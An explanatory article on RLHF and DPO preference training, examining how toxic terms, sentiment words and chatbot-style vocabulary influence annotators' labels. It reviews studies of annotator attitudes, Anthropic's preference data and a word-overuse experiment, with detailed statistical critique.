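# How toxic and sentiment-bearing words influence human preference labels for language model training

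## From a choice between two responses to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing. After this stage, it can continue a question in many ways, some useful and some rude. To make the useful ones more likely, developers collect preference labels. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards responses of the preferred kind. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although several methods derived from it don't use reinforcement learning.

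A preference label records which response an annotator chose, but not why. The label is the same whether the annotator weighed every sentence or rejected a sound answer because of one insult, and training applies it to the whole response, including the sound parts. So it matters a good deal how often people choose based on a few words, and which words those are.

### Eight tokens, one difference

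A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives each token in a response a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these token probabilities.

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, together with a label that makes one the chosen response and the other the rejected one. Here is an invented pair. Somebody asks why their cake sank in the middle, and the model offers two replies (counting each word as one token and leaving out the full stop):

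| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | That | happens | when | a | cook | opens | the | oven |
| Rejected | That | happens | when | a | fool | opens | the | oven |

The two replies give the same baking advice and differ only in the fifth word, so an annotator who prefers the first is either reacting to that word or choosing at random. In real pairs, two responses from the same model usually differ in length, content and tone at once, so nobody can tell from the label which difference influenced the annotator.

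A lexical cue is a word that shifts judgements of a reply regardless of the rest of its content. "Fool" is a lexical cue if it lowers people's opinion of a reply in this way. It is also a toxic term, a category that includes the swearwords, insults, slurs and threats that readers or automatic classifiers tend to treat as a sign of toxicity. And it is a polarity word, meaning a word with positive or negative sentiment, such as "wonderful" or "weak". Some polarity words are not toxic terms; "weak" is negative but offends hardly anyone. Toxic terms and polarity words are not necessarily lexical cues, because whether a word shifts judgements depends on the people or classifiers judging the reply and has to be tested by experiment.

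A sentiment lexicon is a list of words, each marked as positive or negative and often given a strength. A program can score a text by looking up its words in the list and adding their values. This takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it ignores how a sentence uses a word. For example, if the lexicon lists "pretty" as positive, the word adds to the score of "a pretty dull film".

### Turning choices into rewards

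To train on choices, researchers need a bridge from "this one won" to a number. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it:

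$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the "cook" reply has a reward of 1.5 and the "fool" reply a reward of −0.5. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that 88 annotators in 100 will choose "cook". Rewards of 101.5 and 99.5 would give the same prediction, because the gap is still 2. With no gap the predicted probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 4 it is about 0.98.

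A single word causes the whole gap of 2 in this pair. The formula doesn't represent that, and two replies with no words in common could have the same gap. It also doesn't represent differences between people. It can't distinguish a population in which everyone picks "cook" 88% of the time from one in which 88% of people always reject the insult and the other 12% always prefer it, perhaps because they find it funny.

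Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so the classic RLHF procedure estimates them with a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

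where φ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. With the rewards above, the cake pair contributes a loss of 0.13. Had the annotator preferred "fool", the same rewards would have cost 2.13, and training would have pushed the two numbers towards each other and eventually past.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

The reward model then serves as the judge while the language model practises. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, this stage looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

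$$\mathbb{E}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the model writes. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually after some ordinary training on good examples. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy. For each response the trained model writes, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, then average over responses. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the divergence.

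A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the language model's output close to that text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues, gives an early example of what happens without the penalty. A model trained this way against a mock sentiment score responded to a passage about a woman's love for a man with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and two separate samples were identical. The mean score was about +8.0. When a bonus for variety was added, the output was still gibberish and the mean score was just as high.

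How hard β pulls is easy to underestimate. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the cake pair, with its reward gap of 2, a β of 1 makes the "cook" reply about 7.4 times more likely relative to the "fool" reply than it was in the reference model. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is $e^{20}$, or roughly 485 million. An annotator's mild distaste for one word can become something close to a ban, provided training actually reaches the solution (in practice it may stop well short).

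### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF done this way needs two rounds of training, and the second is known to be hard to tune. Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO trains the language model directly on the preference data, whereas RLHF uses the data to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model.

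The trick is to run the exact solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is a nuisance, since computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry only asks for the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing beyond the pair, the model in training and the frozen reference:

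$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The formula measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, subtracts the same measure for the rejected response, and scales the result by β. It penalises the model when the result is small or negative. The formula has no separate KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model in the denominators.

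At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on the cake pair is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the "cook" reply is twice as likely as under the reference model and the "fool" reply is a quarter as likely. The log ratios are then 0.69 and −1.39, and their difference is 2.08. Multiplying this by β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, gives 0.21, which implies a preference for "cook" of only 0.55. The loss has fallen only to 0.59, so most of the possible reduction is still to come.

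DPO is a sequence-level objective in the sense that it compares complete responses, each with its own ratio in the loss, and has no labels for individual words. Liu, Bai and colleagues object that its derivation treats each response as a single choice, like one arm of a slot machine, and so ignores differences in importance between tokens. But a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the loss still affects individual words, though how it is divided among them is not obvious.

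### Human labels and proxy labels

This mathematics is the same whether the label comes from a person or is a proxy label, which a classifier or some other automatic score assigns in a person's place. Papers on preference training often use both kinds and discuss them together, but only human labels can provide evidence about people.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had gathered from human annotators. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, each ending with two responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. Human labels like these are noisy. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO's summaries with those of a rival method, two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% in a comparison where one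 side was plainly worse.

Rafailov and colleagues' third task was to write positive film reviews, and no human judged the responses. The task has since become a standard test bed. Researchers take GPT-2 Large, a mid-sized model, already trained on reviews from the film site IMDb. They give it the first few tokens of a real review, sample two completions, and run a sentiment classifier on both. The completion the classifier rates as more likely to be positive becomes the chosen response. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) uses this version with openings of five to eight tokens. Rafailov and colleagues originally sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs, which produced 150,000 labels.

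Under this rule, a completion that scores 0.51 beats one that scores 0.50 just as surely as 0.99 beats 0.01. Some variants use more of the information in the score. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) converts it to log-odds and uses these as rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, so a completion with a 0.9 probability of being positive is preferred to one with a 0.6 probability 86% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, uses the size of the gap between two responses' rewards to set how far apart training should push them. Its reward is one plus the probability of "positive" when the classifier labels a text positive, and one minus the probability of "negative" when it does not. The reward therefore jumps from just under 0.5 to just over 1.5 when a text barely crosses the classifier's threshold, and in a short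 review a single polarity word could be enough to cause this.

Proxy labels are useful because the classifier defines what counts as good, so researchers can measure exactly how much reward a training method gains and how much divergence that requires. They can't do this when the true reward is a human preference they can't observe directly. The drawback is circularity. A sentiment classifier responds to sentiment by design, so it scores a dull positive review above a sharp, well-argued negative one. If a model trained on its labels favours polarity words, the training has recovered a property of the classifier, and the result doesn't show whether a human reader would have chosen the same reviews.

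"Proxy" is also used more loosely. Christopoulou and colleagues classify summarization as a "proxy-preference" set-up because summary quality stands in for preference, although the labels come from Stiennon's human annotators. Their code-generation task uses proxy labels in the strict sense, since programs are marked as chosen if they pass their unit tests and rejected if they fail.

### The claim that a few words decide

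In the abstract of *SparsePO*, Christopoulou and colleagues write that human preference is "often dependent on specific words or phrases", and give the example that "existence of toxic terms leads to non-preferred responses". They therefore argue that training should not weight all tokens equally, and they build a method that learns a separate weight for each token.

The two quoted statements differ in strength. "Often" allows many exceptions and, without a number attached, is hard to refute. "Leads to" is an unqualified causal claim, and exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a reader who asks what an insult in a novel means will probably prefer the reply that repeats the word and explains it. The step to unequal weights needs a separate argument, because someone could accept that single words decide many labels and still expect training with a whole-response loss to isolate those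 words without such weights, given enough pairs in which the other words vary.

Christopoulou and colleagues call their starting point an "observation", but in the 2024 text they use it as a premise. They support it with results from training a model with DPO on film-review pairs, after which tokens such as "pretty" and "weak" had gained the most probability relative to the reference model. But a classifier produced the labels, "pretty" comes from the phrase "pretty good", and Christopoulou and colleagues themselves find the pattern inconsistent, with high values on stray tokens too. They also cite *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which concerns the tokens a model can most usefully train on. That is evidence about learning efficiency, and annotators might be attending to something else.

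The one experiment with human labels on harmful content uses Anthropic's dialogues. It tests the trained models on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks and does not examine which words drove the labels. Toxic terms come up again only in the discussion, where Christopoulou and colleagues report that the method did best on this dataset when it gave zero weight to a large share of tokens. They conjecture that this setting worked because a toxic term is enough to make a response bad.

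The abstract of the version that Christopoulou and colleagues published in November 2025 repeats the claim with the word order barely changed, and still introduces the method as "based on this observation". It reports how trained models perform on what it calls preference proxies and mentions no study of annotators. A direct test of the claim would be much like the cake pair, with people saying which they prefer of two responses that differ by only one word.

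## How offensive words affect annotators' judgements

Research on abusive language, in which people rate how offensive single posts are, comes closest to such a test. Word counts in labelled preference data provide cruder evidence. Both kinds of evidence require distinguishing toxic terms from toxic meaning, because annotators can react to either.

### Toxic words and toxic meaning

In the cake pair, "fool" is a fair reason to reject the reply because it insults the person who asked and adds nothing to the advice. A threat or a slur against a group of people is an even better reason. In these cases the word is part of what makes the response harmful.

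Other texts contain the same kinds of words but harm nobody. "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt" is a complaint about mosquito bites. A model that answers a question about a politician's insults has to quote them. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves in a friendly way, and then its meaning depends on the speaker and the listener. Counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge abuse, often repeats the abuse. For example, "Don't call her an idiot, she's right about the rent" contains an insult but defends its target.

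A text can express prejudice without toxic terms. "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" contains no word that a list of obscenities would catch. An annotator who rejected every text with a toxic term would reject the mosquito complaint and accept this sentence, while an annotator who judged by meaning would do the reverse. Both would label the cake pair the same way, because judging by toxic terms and judging by meaning give the same result there. Only pairs for which the two criteria give different results can show which one an annotator used.

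### Ratings of swearing, dialect and prejudice

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies with participants from the United States. For the first, they chose 15 posts whose wording is a poor guide to whether they are prejudiced. Five contain vulgar words but no prejudice, including the one about mosquito bites. Five express prejudice against Black people without vulgarity, including the remark about doctors. The other five contain neither and are in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans that readers and classifiers often mistake for offensive language. Sap and colleagues excluded slurs from the vulgar posts and used a post only if three trained assistants agreed on its category. The 15 posts include no quotation or counterspeech.

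Each of 641 participants rated every post on how offensive it seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The first two ratings were so closely correlated that Sap and colleagues averaged them into one offensiveness score. Participants then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including traditionalism (valuing obedience, self-restraint and custom), language purism (believing that there is a proper English) and racist beliefs, which Sap and colleagues measured with an established scale of resentment towards minorities and denial of discrimination. The participants were 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

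Participants rated the anti-Black posts as far more offensive and racist than either of the other groups. The differences ranged from 2.4 to 3.6 in Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.8 large). Participants rated vulgar posts slightly more offensive than posts in African American English, with a d of 0.29. People who read these posts one at a time evidently responded much more to prejudice than to swearwords. The study can't show how much a swearword adds by itself, because nobody rated the mosquito post without its swearword. The five vulgar posts also contain no insults aimed at the reader, such as "fool".

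Participants disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. The table shows how strongly participants' attitudes correlated with their ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. A dash means that Sap and colleagues found no significant association.

| Participants with higher scores for | Vulgar posts, rated offensive | African American English, rated racist | Anti-Black posts, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
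| Traditionalism | 0.25 | – | −0.21 |
| Conservative politics | 0.17 | 0.08 (borderline) | −0.37 |
| Language purism | 0.11 | – | −0.15 |
| Racist beliefs | – | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| Valuing freedom of offensive speech | – | – | −0.39 |
| Seeing hate speech as harmful | – | – | 0.45 |
| Altruism | – | – | 0.38 |
| Empathy | – | – | 0.29 |

Traditional and conservative participants found vulgarity more offensive than others did, and prejudice less offensive. The effects for vulgarity are modest. Traditionalism accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings of the vulgar posts (the squared correlation), while racist beliefs account for 26% of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts. Neither gender nor race predicted ratings of the vulgar posts. Women rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did (d = 0.32), and Black participants rated them as more offensive than white participants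 did (d = 0.30).

Dialect had even weaker effects. None of the attitudes or identities predicted how offensive people found the posts in African American English, and Black and white participants' ratings didn't differ detectably (d = 0.14). The only associations were with ratings of how racist the posts were, and these were tiny.

The second study looks more like ordinary annotation work. Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from two existing collections and recruited 173 participants to rate them. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. The categories could now overlap, so a post in dialect might also contain swearwords or slurs. Conservative participants rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21. Traditionalism predicted higher offensiveness ratings (0.14), and valuing freedom of offensive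 speech predicted higher racism ratings (0.22). The regression adjusts for each participant's general harshness, so these coefficients aren't comparable with the correlations in the table.

The coefficient linking conservative politics to ratings of racism rose from 0.21 to 0.47 for dialect posts containing one particular reclaimed slur. This is the strongest evidence in either study that a word can influence some annotators and not others. It is not proof, because posts with the slur may differ from the rest in other ways.

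### From rating a post to choosing a response

An annotator's attitudes can affect ratings and comparisons quite differently. If an annotator rates every text one point more offensive than most people would, the extra point cancels out when they compare two responses. But a dislike of swearing still affects the comparison when only one response contains swear words.

A plain choice between two responses, like the classifier's labels for film reviews, also leaves out how large the difference was. Weak attitudes like those in the table could therefore decide the label when the responses are otherwise equal, but have no effect when one is clearly better.

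Annotators' choices also depend on the question they are asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks used to collect Anthropic's dialogues. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or other assistance and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful responses, a practice known as red teaming, and picked the more *harmful* one, which counts as the rejected response. Crowdworkers could also indicate how strong their preference was.

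In the harmlessness data, the rejected response is the one the worker picked as worse, so a worker who picked the one with a slur may have been following the instructions. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, give the wording of a very similar Anthropic task, which asked people to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Since this wording explicitly includes offensive language, swearwords and insults were obvious things to look for.

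Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that Bai and colleagues deliberately gave workers no definition of harm, hoping for more varied data. The resulting prompts ranged from questions about violent crime to one asking what the model would write with alphabet soup. Slurs and crime vocabulary are typical of the harmlessness portion, while words like "oregano" are typical of the helpfulness portion. Identity terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are also more frequent in the harmlessness prompts, which matters for reward models that score such terms low.

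Chehbouni and colleagues then read about 4,200 of the chosen responses in the harmlessness data. In 11.8% of them, the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but were chosen over something worse. When a garbled response is chosen over one with a slur, the label correctly marks it as less harmful, but DPO will still train the model towards garbled text.

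Annotators also chose some harmful responses that contain no toxic words. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) quotes one that tells the user "I think you need to get a new mom," which a word list would not flag.

Rejection does not reliably indicate harm either. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a filter based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified 87.2% of the rejected responses in 49,388 Anthropic pairs as safe and 6.6% of the chosen ones as unsafe. Only 3,969 pairs, or 8%, combined a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. The 6.6% is far below the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found by hand, but their sample came only from the red-teaming task, and an automatic filter may miss harm that a human reader notices. In one pair, a user had apparently asked for a senator's home address. The rejected response politely declined to give it, and the chosen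 one was "Sure, what's your question?"

### How often the response with more toxic terms loses

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, come closest to measuring how annotators treated toxic terms in this data. They tested rules for labeling response pairs without human help against 14,472 of Anthropic's human labels. Three of the rules count words from lists found on the internet and label the response with fewer of them as preferred. If the counts are equal, the rule gives no label.

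| Word list | Pairs in which the rule gives an answer | How often annotators had chosen the response with fewer listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive words | 1.3% (about 190 pairs) | 60.0% |
| Harmful words | 4.4% (about 640 pairs) | 57.8% |
| "Bad" words, mostly obscene or vulgar | 1.9% (about 270 pairs) | 57.3% |

Random choice would give 50%. With only 190 pairs, the figure for offensive words could be anywhere between about 53% and 67% from sampling error alone. All three rules did better than the rules Hauptvogel and colleagues based on length, readability or other surface features, none of which exceeded 55%.

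Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found a similar number using a different method in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They ran about 100,000 Anthropic pairs through the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that has its own biases. The toxicity score exceeded 0.5 for 8.6% of the rejected responses and 5.7% of the chosen ones. About 60% of the highly toxic responses were therefore rejected ones, but this counts responses individually, so it doesn't show how often a toxic response was paired with a clean one.

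The 60% figure is well short of the claim in *SparsePO* that toxic terms lead to rejection, since the response with more offensive words won 40% of the time. But Anthropic's labels are hard to predict. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that used the whole of each response ranked only 69% of held-out pairs correctly. Compared with that, a rule based only on swearwords does rather well in the few pairs where it applies.

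Even if the three lists never overlapped, they would separate the responses in fewer than 8% of pairs, so listed words can't have decided more labels than that. The lists may omit milder insults, so the true share of pairs with some toxic difference could be higher. But it would have to be much higher to justify saying that human preference in this dataset "often" depends on toxic terms.

Both teams' percentages pool the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, although workers picked the better response in the helpfulness task and the worse one in the harmlessness task. The link between toxic terms and rejection may well be stronger in the red-teaming pairs alone, but neither team reports those pairs separately. The percentages also show only a correlation. A response full of slurs usually says something hateful, so annotators who judged purely by meaning would reject it just as often.

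Machine-generated labels show a different pattern. Hauptvogel and colleagues made the same counts in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. In one version, the chosen responses contained 317 listed harmful words and the rejected ones 238. The chosen responses also tend to be longer, which gives them more room for any kind of word. The researchers didn't trust the pattern to hold in new data and wrote no rule based on it.

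### When harm ratings are unstable

These counts assume that each label accurately records what the annotator thought. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is always true. Part of their evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts to an AI system, not its responses, from 0 to 100. As in Sap's studies, the annotators rated each text individually.

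Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they calculated an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of the ratings within a theme divided by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings within a theme were about as scattered as a random selection of their ratings. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people for each request and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful".

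The more consistent half of annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half, but the paper doesn't explain how the percentage follows from these counts. If it combines both counts and the dataset has about 150 prompts, then removing the inconsistent annotators flips the classification for about 11% of prompts.

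The ratio is also not enough to show that an annotator is inconsistent. Someone who gives 5 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's address has a wide spread within the privacy theme for a good reason. In addition, the filter removes the more lenient half of the annotators. With a fixed threshold and an average gap of 13 points, some verdicts will flip whether or not the removed ratings were noise. The flips show that a verdict from five people can depend heavily on which five they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

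The researchers also examined wording more directly, by comparing the same annotator's ratings of two requests that one of them had judged equivalent in meaning. They used three such pairs, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. In one pair, both requests were for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The version about overriding "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms averaged 79.6, while the version about manipulating "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 64.7. One annotator rated the first version 100 and the second 0.

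Large individual differences were almost as common in a second pair, about finding weaknesses in software (22%, against 24% for the reactor pair). But the averages for its two versions were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences cancelled out, as noise would. The differences for the reactor pair didn't cancel out, which is consistent with a lexical cue, though its two versions differ in too many words to tell which one was responsible. Neither pair contained toxic terms. Ratings can also vary when the wording stays the same. In another dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

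When a label rests on one word, its reliability depends on how far people agree about that word. If 88 annotators in 100 choose "cook" over "fool", a majority of five independent annotators will choose it about 99% of the time, and swapping the panel will seldom change the label. If the word is a friendly swearword and 60 in 100 prefer the reply without it, a majority of five will pick that reply only 68% of the time, and a panel with fewer traditionalists might choose the other. In Anthropic's procedure, the worker who held the conversation also chose between the responses, so each pair had only one annotator. In that case, 40 labels in 100 would favour the swearword, and the training loss would give each of them the same weight as a label on which everyone agrees.

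## How sentiment and style words affect which response annotators prefer

In Anthropic's data, the two responses differ in their use of listed offensive or harmful words in fewer than 8% of pairs. If single words often decide labels, milder words must decide most of them. Likely candidates are praise ("great question"), negative terms ("weak"), confident phrasing, and words readers associate with chatbots, such as "delve".

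### Correlations and matched pairs

The easiest way to study sentiment and style words is to count how often responses containing a given word win in existing preference labels. If responses containing "unfortunately" lose 60% of the time, annotators may dislike the word itself, or they may dislike refusals, because models tend to write "unfortunately" just before they decline a request. Length causes a similar problem, since longer responses are more likely to contain any given word and often win for other reasons.

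A regression can partly correct for this by including length and other features alongside the word. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes such a correction for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The model rankings changed after LMSYS controlled for length and markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. These corrections cover only measured features. LMArena describes its analysis as observational and warns that positive sentiment may simply go along with better answers.

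An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by using matched pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ only in the wording under study. If the experimenter randomises which version appears on the left and people choose one version more often, the wording must be the reason. The experiment needs many texts as well as many people, because a word like "nuanced" may suit one paragraph and look silly in another.

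Polarity words are hard to study by substitution. Replacing "strong" with "weak" in feedback on an essay changes the verdict as well as the tone, and a reader who thinks the essay is strong will reject the new version as wrong. Praise for the user is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can add or remove "Great question!" without changing the advice. Some near-synonyms, such as "problem" and "challenge", can also be swapped without changing the substance of a response.

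### Chatbot vocabulary in scientific abstracts

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used pairs that come fairly close to this ideal. They suspected that chatbots overuse certain words because annotators prefer those words, but so slightly that nobody had noticed.

Juzek and Ward first looked for words that Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, uses more than Llama 3.2-3B Base, the version without the later training. They had both models continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from their halfway points, which produced more than two million words per model. The abstracts dated from 2020, before chatbots were common. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used all but one of these more than the human-written abstracts did. Juzek and Ward consider DPO, which Meta used to train its Llama 3 chat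 models, the most plausible source of the difference. But the Instruct model also went through instruction tuning and safety training, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Each word then received a score, which is its percentage increase from the base model to the Instruct model, divided by 1,000:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{1000}\cdot\frac{f_{\mathrm{Instruct}}(w)-f_{\mathrm{Base}}(w)}{f_{\mathrm{Base}}(w)}\cdot 100$$

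Here $f$ is the number of times the word occurs per million words. The score of a text is the sum of the scores of its words.

| Word | Uses per million, Base | Uses per million, Instruct | Score for one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8.3 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4.8 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2.8 |
| radar (noun) | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2.6 |

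"Radar" is on the list by accident. A few of the 2020 abstracts were about radar, and the Instruct model kept writing about it while the base model moved to other topics. The highest scores are also sensitive to chance. The base model used "nuanced" only once or twice, a rate of 0.6 per million, so a few more chance occurrences would have cut the word's score by half or more.

To make the pairs, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They discarded versions with fewer than 90 or more than 110 words. They also discarded versions containing any of 21 notorious words, such as "delve" and "realm", because readers had already begun to react against them. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring remaining versions of each abstract, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps and similar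 lengths. The word-rich versions averaged 7.2 in score and 105 words in length, against 1.7 and 104 words for the word-poor versions.

These pairs control for length and topic, but the model wrote each version from scratch rather than swapping individual words, so two versions can also differ in sentence structure and in what they claim. Juzek and Ward read through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of such differences, though they don't rule them out.

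Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants, about 90% of them from African countries and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs, plus five items that checked attention and English, and said which version they preferred overall. They excluded 158 people who failed the attention checks, 11 who completed too few items, and 18 who answered too fast to have read the texts. This left 213 participants and 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

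Participants chose the word-rich version over the word-poor version 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried annotators may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. If so, excluding the fastest readers would have hidden part of the effect.

The result reversed for pairs whose word-rich version contained "nuanced": participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. These percentages imply that the word appeared in about 8 of the 30 pairs. It also distorts the scores, because a single "nuanced" adds 8.3, which is more than the average total for a word-rich version. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and they think the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does. "Nuanced" fits their hypothesis poorly, because the Instruct model's use of it rose more than that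 of any other word, yet participants tended to reject it. Meta's annotators may have had different tastes, or may have labelled their data before the word became familiar.

### Whether 52.4% differs from chance

Juzek and Ward's main analysis is a chi-square test of the 52.4% result against an even split (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01). The test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. If they are, the standard error is 0.5/√4039, or 0.8 percentage points, and 52.4% is three standard errors above 50%.

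But the ratings aren't independent. Each participant gave about 19 of them, and they all concern the same 30 pairs. If the word-rich version in one pair also makes a more interesting claim, most of the 135 people who rate that pair will prefer that version, and the chi-square test will treat their agreement as 135 separate pieces of evidence that the words affect preference.

A mixed-effects model allows for such differences between participants and between pairs. Juzek and Ward fitted one and reported an average share of 0.524 with z = 33.2 and p < 0.001, which looks overwhelming. The z value is the estimate divided by its standard error, so the standard error must be 0.524/33.2, or 0.0158. This z compares the share with zero, though, and a share of zero would mean that nobody ever chose a word-rich version. The comparison that matters is with 0.5:

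$$\frac{0.524-0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5$$

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.3% to 55.5%. Juzek and Ward conclude that participants "systematically and significantly prefer" the word-rich versions, but their own model doesn't support this conclusion for abstracts and participants in general. The results are compatible with no preference at all, and also with a preference about twice as large as the one they observed.

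The uncertainty may be larger still. The model's reported variance between participants is 0.104, which alone would imply a standard error of about 0.022 with 213 participants. The reported standard error for the whole model is only 0.0158, so the published figures are inconsistent.

The share of people choosing the word-rich version typically varied by nearly 8 percentage points from pair to pair, three times the average effect. This figure is the square root of the variance between pairs, 0.006, which Juzek and Ward describe as low. If the variation follows a bell curve, most people would prefer the word-poor version in about 4 pairs out of 10.

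Adding pairs would have helped more than collecting more ratings of the same pairs. If the true share is 52.4%, an experiment with this standard error has only about a one-in-three chance of distinguishing it from 50%. Collecting ten ratings for each of 420 pairs would require about the same total number of ratings and raise that chance to about 80%, ignoring differences between participants.

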